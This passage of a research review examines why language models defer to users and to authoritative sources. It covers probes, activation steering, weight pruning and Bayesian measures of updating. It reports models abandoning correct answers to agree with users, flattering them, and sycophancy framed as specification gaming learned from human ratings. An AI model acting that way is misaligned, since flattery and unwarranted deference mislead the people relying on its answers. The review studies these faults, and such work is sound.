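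Such an endorsement isn't always a mistake. An analyst who studied 2,400 accounts may have a better estimate than a partner with a hunch, even if the interval contains a typing error. But an impossible figure is evidence of carelessness, so it should lower trust in the analyst's other work somewhat. The counts are approximate because another model classified the reasoning. In a sample of 100 cases, it marked 21 as questioning the figures and a human reader marked 24, but only 13 cases were marked by both.

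Hints about conflicts of interest had almost no effect. They changed the SPI by an average of 0.018, compared with 0.445 for adding a sensible method and valid statistics to a bare claim. But many of the hints were oblique. One hint in the chat was that a customer "came in on the B", meaning that the customer had invested in the start-up.

### Telling models to check

Pradhan and Goley tried to make the models use the warning signs they could detect. One added instruction was to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. They also tried a checklist that listed the kinds of error in the experiment, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed. The table shows the SPI with impossible statistics first, then with valid ones.

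| Model | No added instruction | Verify the statistics | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

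The instruction to verify lowered every model's trust in valid statistics. Sonnet's trust in the valid figures fell slightly more than its trust in the impossible ones, and Qwen's fell by the same amount for both. Pradhan and Goley call the effect of both instructions blanket skepticism, because every model whose trust in the impossible figures clearly fell also trusted the valid ones less.

That description understates the checklist's benefit. The checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, for example from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. Discrimination improved in every model, even though general willingness to trust the analyst fell in some and rose in others. As Pradhan and Goley acknowledge, a checklist that names the errors in advance is still an unrealistic remedy, because whoever writes it has to know what is wrong with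 the evidence.

### Lucky, old and anonymous evidence

A passage can also give a weak reason for a correct answer. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with such passages in *From Evidence to Belief*. They used the definition of confirmation from Bayesian epistemology, in which evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), and irrelevant evidence leaves the probability of H unchanged.

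*Coincidental* evidence leads to the right answer by luck. For a question about which part of a cell converts food into energy, one passage said only that a discussion had "evoked thoughts of" mitochondria. On science questions, such passages raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 88%, close to the 92% it reached with a proper explanation. But its average stated confidence fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.2%, while a proper explanation raised it to 98.6%.

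Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognize unreliable evidence. The models' stated confidence suggests otherwise, because it rose when the reason given for an answer was good but not when it was lucky. In the lucky case, the models adopted the answer without reporting higher confidence, although two other measures of confidence, the probabilities assigned to the answers and the agreement among repeated answers, rose slightly. The passage may also have helped the model retrieve information it already had, in which case adopting the answer was reasonable.

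That explanation fits arithmetic problems less well because the model has to work out the answer. In these problems, the coincidental evidence was a faulty calculation that ended in the right number. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24% to 54%, but its stated confidence fell from 92% to 83%. GPT-3.5's confidence rose from 74% to 99%, about as high as with a correct calculation, so there was no sign that it had detected the faulty steps.

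In another test, Kim and colleagues used passages that all supported the right answer but varied in strength. They compared a reputable source with an anonymous post, recent findings with older ones, and controlled experiments with casual observations. Models generally stated higher confidence when given the stronger version, but they didn't always answer better, and they were more accurate with the less credible source than with the more credible one. Lower confidence in older findings isn't necessarily justified, since an old experiment on mitochondria may be as good as a new one.

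On the science questions, irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence from 92.5% to 86.1% and GPT-3.5's from 85.1% to 71.4%, though they should have had no effect. Passages from a different field did less harm than passages from the same field. Both models are old, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

### What probes can read

A model's answers alone can't show whether it failed to detect a warning sign or detected it but didn't use it, so researchers examine the calculations inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*, which the next layer takes as input.

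A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict which of two kinds of prompt it was given. Pradhan and Goley averaged the activations for each kind and took the difference between the two averages. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its activation lies along the direction of this difference. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

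They trained each probe on one version of the task and tested it on another, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing words from a single example. A probe for sensible versus unsuitable methodology transferred well, with an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Differences in message length and jargon couldn't fully explain this. A probe for valid versus impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. The models therefore had a general representation of suitable methodology, but the probes found no general representation of whether the numbers were possible.

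Pradhan and Goley report that probes could distinguish valid claims from impossible ones across versions when the claim stood alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, but performed at chance when the models combined sources. However, the scores for isolated claims also count a consistently wrong probe as successful. A probe trained on the public-health version classified every venture-capital example backwards, which counted as perfect separation. A signal that marks impossible claims in one setting and valid claims in another isn't a general warning. The probes may have detected features such as long strings of zeros, which appear in the impossible marketing and venture-capital figures but not in the public-health ones.

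Some information about the flaw also remained when sources were combined. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on the venture-capital version still separated valid from impossible intervals with an AUC of 0.995. The model's activations differed between the two sets of numbers, but this doesn't establish that it represented one set as impossible.

### Tracing what affects the answer

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. *Causal tracing* tests for use by interfering with the calculation. Pradhan and Goley first ran a prompt normally. They ran it again after adding random noise to the model's representation of the analyst's method and statistics, which changed the estimate. Then they repeated the noisy run but restored the original activations at one layer and one part of the text, and measured how much of the original estimate came back:

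$$\rho=\frac{E_{\text{restored}}-E_{\text{noisy}}}{E_{\text{clean}}-E_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Here E is the expected first digit of the estimate. A ρ of 1 means the restored activations carry enough information to recover the original answer, and a ρ of 0 means restoring them made no difference.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's description had a large effect in the earlier layers. Around layers 46 to 52 of 64, the position just before the model's answer became more important. Whether the statistics in the description were valid or impossible made no visible difference. The curves for the two cases were nearly identical, and a separate analysis of the model's components found none that pushed the estimate away from the analyst when the statistics were impossible.

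The description mattered much less when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst. Pradhan and Goley think this is because consensus reduces the influence of presentation. The reduction may also come partly from the design, since ignoring the analyst changes the estimate less when the other sources give similar numbers. The tracing made the model answer immediately, so it can't show what happens during extended reasoning, though the behavioral results were similar with reasoning on and off.

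### Swapping authority between prompts

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested more directly whether a model uses a signal that researchers can read. They gave models false claims about colors, worded with high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority (an "unverified rumor" that the grass is purple). They estimated an authority direction from similar prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction couldn't simply encode a conflict between the claim and what the model knew.

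Adding a multiple of this direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activations on low-authority prompts raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 14% to 76%. Subtracting it on high-authority prompts cut the share from 90% to 6%. But a large enough change to the activations might alter the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so Shih and colleagues also tested values that occurred naturally. They took a pair of prompts that differed only in authority, measured how far each activation lay along the direction, and swapped those two values, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged. They repeated this at eight layers.

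Let p_H and p_L be the shares of answers that follow high- and low-authority prompts, and let p_{L←H} be the share after a low-authority prompt receives the high-authority values. They measured the effect as

$$\text{gap closure}=\frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H}-p_L)+(p_H-p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H-p_L}$$

The effects of the two swaps added up to 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo, where a complete reversal of the two conditions would score 200%. On average, a single swap covered about a third of the gap in Qwen and 15% in OLMo. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. The models did use the signal, but most of authority's effect must have come through other mechanisms.

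The direction was also partly specific to the task. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from color questions closed only 9%. Shih and colleagues closed 68% by inserting values from color prompts along the materials direction. Inserting the average high-authority or low-authority value worked about as well, so individual prompts probably contributed little beyond whether authority was high or low.

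For facts about states and countries, a probe could separate high from low authority almost perfectly, even when its direction came from the other kind of fact. Changing the stated authority changed how often the model followed the prompt by 45 to 49 percentage points, but swapping values along the probe's direction at a single layer changed it by less than 4. The model may have used a different representation for these facts, or the swap may have needed several layers, as it did for colors.

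### Where authority takes effect

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) tried to locate the point at which an authoritative hint changes a model's answer. They gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters medical exam questions with the same wrong hint, attributed to people ranging from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The models followed the hint more often when the person's rank was higher. When the hint came from the physician, their accuracy on questions they had previously answered correctly fell to between 15% and 34%.

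They then translated each layer's activations into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. The physician's wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. A probe trained to read the correct answer from prompts without a hint also failed after this point, and its accuracy in Gemma fell from over 90% to about 5%.

Joswin and colleagues call this the erasure of knowledge, but the evidence doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. On prompts without a hint, the model's intended answer was the correct one, so the probe may have learned to detect the intended answer. It would then fail whenever the intended answer changed, even if the correct answer remained elsewhere in the activations.

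They also found that adding the difference the physician's hint made to a question's activations reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers, while adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%. They infer that authority has no general direction, which seems to conflict with the results of Shih and colleagues' swaps. However, the difference for a single question reflects both the suggested answer and the physician's authority, and averaging would cancel out the different answers. Shih and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing prompts that made the same claim.

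Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, derived a direction from writing style alone by comparing correct answers written in the style of an expert with correct answers in the style of a novice, without labeling the writers. Subtracting this direction in the middle layers reduced the models' deference to authority. Models may therefore represent experts' writing style and experts' titles in partly the same way, which fits the models' sensitivity to the style of methodology in the work chats.

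A source's authority and a user's opinion appear to have partly separate effects on models. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) attributed the same wrong answer to either a "verified source" or a user who claimed to be an expert. In Qwen3.5, removing the direction for the source reduced agreement with the source by 70 percentage points and with the user by 17. Removing the direction for the user reduced agreement with the source by 11 points and with the user by 42. In Gemma-4, their authority direction indicated whether the prompt contained an endorsement but didn't reliably control whether the model followed it.

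### Surprise at news and surprise at error

A model could also have an internal signal that separates surprising news from surprising errors, but *Autolearn* (2026) shows that surprisal can't serve as that signal. It measured the surprisal of 20 passages with familiar content, 20 with new information and 20 with corrupted information. Surprisal separated the familiar passages from the other 40 without error. But the averages for new and corrupted passages differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 3.52 between familiar and unfamiliar passages. Autolearn therefore adds a verification step before the model learns from a passage.

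Those measurements came from the model's predictions, but *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) looks for surprise in its activations. One kind it looks for is *excess surprise*, which is a token's surprisal minus the average surprisal under the model's predictions at that point. If the model gives heads and tails equal probability, the result of a coin toss has no excess surprise, because either result has exactly the average surprisal. An unexpected name after "the president is" has high excess surprise, whether it reflects a new president or an error.

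No published study appears to separate surprise at true news from surprise at error inside a model. The probes for impossible statistics come closest, but they compare valid and invalid support for the same estimate, and that estimate could be right or wrong in either case. Even a signal that separated the two could track only how well the available evidence supports a surprising claim, not whether the claim is true.

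## Telling sycophancy from warranted updating

A user's opinion is also evidence, though usually weak, so some movement toward it can be justified. Researchers explain movement beyond that in two ways. On the *approval account*, models give way to please users, having learned from human ratings that people like agreement. On the *evidence account*, which Shapira and colleagues defend, models readily revise their answers in response to whatever they read and treat a user's bare assertion as stronger evidence than it is.

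How to fix the problem depends on why models defer. If they defer to win approval, a developer could discourage flattery without affecting how they learn from documents. But if they defer because they overrate claims in the prompt, the same fix might also make them ignore good sources.

Both accounts could be true of one model, since training on ratings may have taught it to overrate users' claims. But they conflict over what drives the behavior after training. If a model is trying to please the user, its answer should depend on whether the user will see it, and the same claim should have much less effect when someone else makes it.

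### The case for approval-seeking

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare responses, a second model called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models gave higher ratings to responses that affirmed the user. In 2024, Denison and colleagues treated sycophancy as a form of specification gaming, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

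User ratings can still reward models for agreeing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic responses higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. But this incentive doesn't show why a model gave a particular wrong answer. People also like an assistant that takes their corrections seriously, so the same ratings could teach a model to give users' claims too much weight as evidence.

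Current models differ greatly in how much they defer. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured deference in ordinary prose, using 349 claims and about 32 prompts for each. Some prompts sounded convinced of the claim and others sounded skeptical. Two other models estimated how much support each prompt and each response expressed, as the price a speaker would pay for a bet worth $1 if the claim is true. For each claim, the researchers then fitted

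$$\text{logit}(c)=\alpha+\beta\,\text{logit}(v)$$

where v is the support in the prompt, c is the support in the response, and the logit is the log-odds. The Pander Score is the average β multiplied by 100.

Among current flagship models, conversational scores ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. At a score of 28, the support in the response might rise from 40% to 60% when the user's expressed belief rises from 20% to 80%. Scores were higher when the user assigned a task that presupposed the claim, even though the researchers kept only tasks for which the claim's truth clearly mattered. On these tasks, Fable 5 scored 19, and the flagships ranged from 17 to 70.

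Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new facts or arguments, but they couldn't remove the user's opinion, because they were measuring its effect. So their scores show how much models defer to users, but not why. A score near zero may mean that a model judges users' claims well or that it seldom changes its position for anyone. The absolute scores also depend on the prompts. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on conversational prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, although the ranking of models barely changed.

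### The same false claim from different sources

To test how much the user matters, Shapira and colleagues kept a false claim fixed and changed who made it. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and the researchers kept the ones that each model answered correctly. To each question they added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that was most plausible according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

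In some versions of the experiment, the user said something like "I believe the answer is C" or passed on the opinion of an unnamed friend. In others, the answer came from a professor, a textbook, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool that the model called. Models followed the credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%.

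The tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much when the user reported it as when the tool returned it directly. This supports the evidence account, because the answer's apparent source mattered more than how it reached the model. A user can therefore also gain most of a tool's credibility by claiming to have used one.

In another test, the user and a source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt, for example "A university professor says the answer is C. I believe the answer is D." The researchers swapped the two answers and varied the order of the sentences. When models changed their answer, they sided with the source more often than with the user, and the margin was often large. This is evidence against the view that models change their answers to win the user's approval, but it doesn't rule that view out, because a user who mentions a professor may well be pleased to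 hear that the professor is right.

### Whether the user will see the answer

A more direct test varied who would see the model's answer. One prompt said that the user would see it and could respond, and the other said that only a private grader would see it. Both said that the model's score depended solely on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by similar amounts under both prompts.

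Models that ignored the description of the audience would have produced the same result, so Shapira and colleagues checked whether the models understood and used it. They asked the models who would receive the answer and added a choice between two moves called RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE always earned 0.4. The highest-scoring choice was therefore RELAY for the user and SAFE for the private grader. In other versions SAFE was always better, so a model couldn't do well by choosing RELAY every time the user would receive the response.

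The result is evidence against the idea that the models calculate what will please a particular reader, but not against the idea that they agree out of habit. If training on ratings taught a model to agree with users, it might agree even when no user is listening. The prompts in both conditions also told the models that approval wouldn't affect their score, which may have weakened any motive to seek approval equally in both. And the models replied with a single letter, so they couldn't soften a disagreement or flatter the user in prose.

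Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put more ordinary kinds of pressure on 14 open-weight models. They attached right and wrong opinions, in 21 wordings, to about 42,000 factual questions. Accuracy differed by at most 2 percentage points between users who added "I will be evaluating your response" and users who said they always trusted AI expertise. Warnings not to let the user down made equally little difference, but they are a poor test of approval-seeking because a warning against wrong answers is also a reason to disagree with the user.

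One result in Shapira and colleagues' appendix fits the approval account better. They tested two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on prompts in which the user wanted a particular answer to be true, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." Although a wish is not evidence about an exam question, wishes shifted Llama's answers about as often as stated opinions did, and shifted Qwen's considerably more often.

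| Share of correct answers abandoned | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| User gives an opinion | 57.4% | 51.3% |
| User expresses a wish | 57.7% | 73.6% |
| User gives an argument after the model's answer | 89.7% | 72.1% |

Some of the wishes resemble requests, such as "Please let it be B", so the models may have been obeying rather than flattering. Either way, misjudged evidence can't explain why they moved. This test didn't include the four frontier models, so it's possible that only small models behave this way.

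### What happens when a model defers less

Shapira and colleagues found that approval-seeking and responses to other sources usually changed together. Opus 5 adopted users' answers far less often than Sonnet 5, but it was also far less likely to adopt a credible source's answers. This is evidence against approval-seeking being a separate motive, since a developer should be able to reduce a separate motive without affecting how a model responds to other sources.

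Comparing models can't establish a connection between how readily they adopt answers from users and from credible sources, because a model that is more certain of its answers will resist everyone. So the researchers also tested two sets of instructions on the same model, one of which told it to value "truthfulness, calibration, and useful disagreement over user approval". Both sets mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to adopt answers from credible sources. The drops in adoption of users' and credible sources' answers had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight models, whose activations the researchers also adjusted directly.

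The remedies could still be useful despite the high correlation, which would be perfect even if every remedy cut deference to users four times as much as deference to sources. Other results from the small models suggest some room for selective improvement. The instruction about approval cut Qwen's deference to wishes from 73.6% to 35.0%, but its deference to opinions only from 51.3% to 43.6%. A gentler instruction to avoid being "overly agreeable" nearly eliminated Llama's response to wishes, but also cut its score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

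### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside Llama and Qwen. Each model has billions of weights, the numbers it learned in training. The researchers wanted to find weights that support sycophancy, remove them, and see whether the model's response to reliable sources also changed.

For each model, they collected 512 examples in which it had given way to an unsupported user. In half of these, the user suggested a wrong option, and in the other half, the user only doubted the right one. They then estimated how removing each weight would affect the sycophantic response. If ℓ is minus the logarithm of the response's probability, setting a weight w to zero changes ℓ by approximately

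$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Suppose w is 0.5 and the slope ∂ℓ/∂w is −0.04. Removing the weight should increase ℓ by 0.02, which makes the response about 2% less likely. The weight's pruning score is the average of this quantity over the 512 examples.

Some high-scoring weights also matter for other tasks. To avoid disrupting those tasks, the researchers repeated the calculation on 512 ordinary factual questions and instructions, but averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction. They excluded the top 0.005% of weights in each matrix by this measure. From the rest, they chose the 1,000 that ranked highest for sycophancy within their own matrices and set them all to zero at once, removing about one in ten million of the weights they could have removed.

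On new questions with the same wording, Llama's rate of giving way fell from 57.4% to 37.5%, and Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 29.4%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices made almost no difference. No score on the general-ability benchmarks fell by more than four points. The models could still learn from examples in the prompt that labels such as "foo" and "bar" stood for particular categories, so they were still using their context.

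But they responded less to reliable sources, including sources that corrected them. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained such a source. The table shows the average change in the log-odds of the asserted answer.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
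| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, removing the weights cut the effect of a reliable correction by 53% but the effect of a user's false claim by only 35%. The result was better in Qwen, where the cuts were 25% and 42%. The removal also weakened Llama's ability to distinguish the two speakers. When both were wrong, Llama moved 0.90 further for a reliable source than for a user before the removal, but only 0.25 further afterward. When both were right, the difference was small before the removal and disappeared afterward. Qwen's differences were much larger, and it kept most of them.

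Some of the lost movement was excessive to begin with. By Guo and colleagues' formula, a source that is 90% accurate justifies a change of about 3.3 in log-odds on a question with four options. Llama's original changes were nearly twice that size, and Qwen's were more than seven times that size. In Llama, the removal brought responses to reliable sources close to the justified amount, but it left the user with almost as much influence as the source.

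The researchers also tested for a shared mechanism by repeating the selection using only examples with reliable sources and no opinion from the user. The selected weights overlapped with the sycophancy weights by 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, the overlap was 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen. Weights selected for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy weights by only about 1%. About a third of the weights were therefore selected again when the user gave no opinion, far more than chance would produce, but most were not.

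The shared weights may do something simpler than weigh evidence. Most examples in both selections involve a sentence that recommends or rejects an option, so the weights might help the model respond to any such sentence. The results for wishes support this reading. Removing the sycophancy weights cut how often Qwen gave in to wishes from 73.6% to 36.0%, even though a wish contains no evidence.

These results come from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the two behaviors better. They also apply only to factual claims. Removing the weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' poems, arguments and mathematics, and it did little to reduce social sycophancy, which is excessive support for users' conduct or self-image. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models affirmed users' actions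 47% more often than humans did on one set of questions. A model can affirm a user's actions without accepting any false fact, so a good explanation of factual sycophancy may not apply to flattery.

### How much movement is too much

To say that a model updated its beliefs too much, an experimenter needs a standard for how much it should have updated. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) derives this standard from the model's own probabilities, which makes it possible to study questions with no agreed answer. The models in the study predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

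Suppose a model reads part of a negotiation and gives a 40% chance of a deal. It then learns that the seller has lowered the price. When asked, it says this would happen in 60% of negotiations that end in a deal and 30% of those that don't. Bayes's theorem gives

$$P^*(\text{deal}\mid\text{price cut})=\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.6\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}\approx57\%$$

To illustrate both of BASIL's measures, suppose the model states a 60% probability of a deal when the prompt mentions only the price cut, 65% when the prompt adds that someone named Emma believes there will be a deal, and 75% when it attributes that belief to the user instead.

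The descriptive measure is the change in log-odds. Attributing the opinion to Emma adds 0.21, and attributing it to the user instead adds another 0.48. Atwell and colleagues treat the 0.48 as sycophancy in the narrow sense, because the 0.21 already accounts for the effect of hearing that somebody holds the belief.

The *normative* measure is the change in distance from the Bayesian answer. The model starts 3 percentage points too high, and the user's opinion moves it to 18 points too high, so its error grows by 15 points. If the model had instead started at 45% and the user had moved it to 55%, its error would have shrunk from 12 points to 2. Atwell and colleagues rightly don't count this as better reasoning, since the model had updated too little on the price cut and the user's pressure only happened to offset that mistake.

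The Bayesian answer of 57% leaves out the opinion. If people who predict a deal are even slightly more accurate than chance, their prediction should raise the correct answer. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would be 67%. The response of 65% to Emma would then be almost right, and the response to the user would be 8 points too high instead of 18. The normative measure therefore exaggerates the error whenever the opinion deserves some weight and the model has moved too far.

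The table shows the average change in log-odds for six models when asked once for each probability.

| Model | Change for a third party | Further change for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Every model's beliefs moved further for the user, by a statistically significant amount. The differences were still positive, at 0.08 to 0.52, when the researchers asked each question five times. For a belief that starts at 50%, the user's extra influence adds less than 2 percentage points in Haiku and 26 in the smallest Llama.

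The error results are less informative than they look. When a model had already moved too far above the Bayesian answer and the user's opinion pushed it further, its error increased by definition, because error is the distance from that answer. Across all cases, stating the user's opinion changed the typical error by between −3 and +6 percentage points. The models' answers were 20 to 45 points from their own Bayesian answers before the user gave an opinion, so sycophancy was a small part of their inconsistency.

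### Training models to be consistent

One remedy in BASIL adjusts the model's probabilities after it has given them. Suppose that outcomes to which a model assigns a 40% probability occur half the time. The method changes a prior of 40% to 50%, which multiplies its odds by 1.5, and then multiplies the odds of the model's later answer by the same amount. In the negotiation, the answer of 60% becomes 69% and the Bayesian answer of 57% becomes 67%. Atwell and colleagues found that adjusting both the prior and the later answer reduced the average error, while adjusting only the prior increased it.

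The method can't make the model weigh evidence better, though. It multiplies the odds of both the model's answer and the Bayesian answer by the same number, so the gap between them in log-odds stays the same. The error in percentage points shrinks only because a given gap in log-odds covers fewer points near 0% or 100%. So the measured sycophancy hardly changed.

Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama with two methods, *BayesSFT* and *BayesDPO*. In BayesSFT, they trained it to reproduce its own most consistent answers, whether the prompt contained no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. In BayesDPO, they showed it pairs of answers and rewarded the one closer to its Bayesian answer. Both methods reduced Bayesian error. The user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with BayesSFT and to 0.41 with BayesDPO.

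BayesSFT narrowed the gap between the effects of a user's opinion and a third party's partly by making the model follow third parties. The effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78. When the researchers asked for each probability five times, the total effect of a user's opinion rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO reduced it with both ways of asking. Both kinds of training treated any response to an opinion as an error, and the study didn't test whether the trained models would still update on an opinion that deserved weight.

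### Confident and unsure answers

A reasonable model should also defend a well-supported answer more often than a guess. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model *belief-consistent* if it doesn't, on average, defer more often when its confidence is higher. The definition doesn't set how often a model should defer, so a model that rarely defers and one that usually does can both meet it.

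Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, told each of seven models that its answer was incorrect and recorded whether the model kept it. Their score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always kept answers more often as its confidence rose. GPT-4o scored 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.88, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56.

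The scores varied between subjects and methods. On short factual questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.64 when the researchers measured confidence by how often it repeated an answer, but −0.89 when they used the probability it assigned to the answer. A low score can therefore mean that the model defends the wrong answers or that the measure of confidence is poor. Telling Llama to hold firm only on answers it was confident in raised its overall score from 0.59 to 0.75 by the repetition measure.

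The score depends on the order of the rates but not on the differences between them. A model that kept 2% of its guesses and 3% of its most confident answers could score 1, even though it abandoned nearly all of its answers.

A positive score fits the evidence account, but a desire for approval that pushed equally hard on every answer would also produce one. If every challenge lowers an answer's log-odds by 2, whatever the reason, a two-way choice held with 60% confidence will flip, while one held with 95% confidence will fall only to 72%. The experiment can therefore show that a model's deference is orderly, but it can't identify the cause.

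Another of their experiments is more informative because nobody expressed an opinion in it. Pal and colleagues gave the models some of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. In six of the seven models, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. Models can therefore misuse new information even when there is no user opinion to agree with, although this test can't show that the same fault makes them agree with users.

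### Why users outweigh other people

Shapira and colleagues found that the frontier models they tested followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and BASIL found the same in all six models it tested. The approval account predicts this result. On the evidence account, there would have to be a reason why the user's opinion should count for more than someone else's.

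One explanation is that the model gets the third party's opinion secondhand, and the user may have misunderstood it. A user who says "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was C" also hasn't endorsed the answer, which may suggest doubt. Suppose the user and the third party are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, but in one report out of ten the user replaces the third party's answer with a random one. The user's own opinion then justifies a change of 0.85 in log-odds, and the third party's reported opinion justifies 0.75. The difference of about 0.09 is close to what BASIL found for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

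The same reasoning can't explain the small Llama models, which gave third parties no weight and the user a great deal. The larger of the two treated the user as right about 65% of the time and the third party as no better than chance. Since the prompt gave no reason to think either person better informed, these models must have responded to something other than the quality of the evidence.

The effects of expertise are also hard to explain if models are weighing evidence. In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, users who claimed to be experts in the subject had almost the same influence as users who said they were not, with accuracy differing by at most 2 points. Models did respond to expertise in other people, and an unnamed expert's wrong opinion was among the most damaging. A model that weighed evidence consistently should respond to expertise in both cases, whereas a sycophantic model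 would have as much reason to agree with a novice as with an expert. But a model might also discount users' claims of expertise because anyone can make them, so the result doesn't establish that the models were sycophantic.

The most persuasive wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" It cut accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. Seo and colleagues attribute this to presenting the opinion as shared by the user and the model. But the prompt already states what "we" think, so a model that replies X may just be answering the question as worded.

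The experiments support the evidence account as an explanation for much, but not all, of what people call factual sycophancy. Models also follow claims from sources they have no reason to please, and follow them more when the claims appear better supported. But small models also yield to wishes, and they give users' claims extra weight that doubts about secondhand reports can't justify. Frontier models give users' claims extra weight too, but the cause is unclear.

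Deference to users could also have a source other than training on ratings. Users are usually right about their own names, files and plans, and an assistant has to accept such statements to be useful. A model that learned this habit could carry it over to exam questions, where users have no special knowledge. Comparing the same model before and after training on ratings would help separate the two explanations, but these experiments tested only models that had already finished their training as assistants.

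## Experiments in which evidence arrives over many turns

In most of the experiments so far, a model read one claim and answered once. In a long conversation, the model has to decide after each message whether to change its view. A message may contain new evidence or correct something the model read earlier, but it may also just repeat a point or apply pressure.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a test in which logic determines the right view after every message. In its rule-discovery task, a hidden rule labels triples of numbers YES or NO, and after each triple the model must say which rules on a list of candidates are still possible. The list might contain three rules: the numbers ascend, their sum is more than 10, or the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5.

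| Turn | What the model reads | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 1: NO | Ascending; range at most 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 9: NO | Range at most 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 6: YES | Range at most 5 |
| 4 | Correction: 1, 2, 9 is YES | Ascending |
| 5 | 9, 2, 4: NO. An expert is sure that the rule is a sum above 10 | Ascending |

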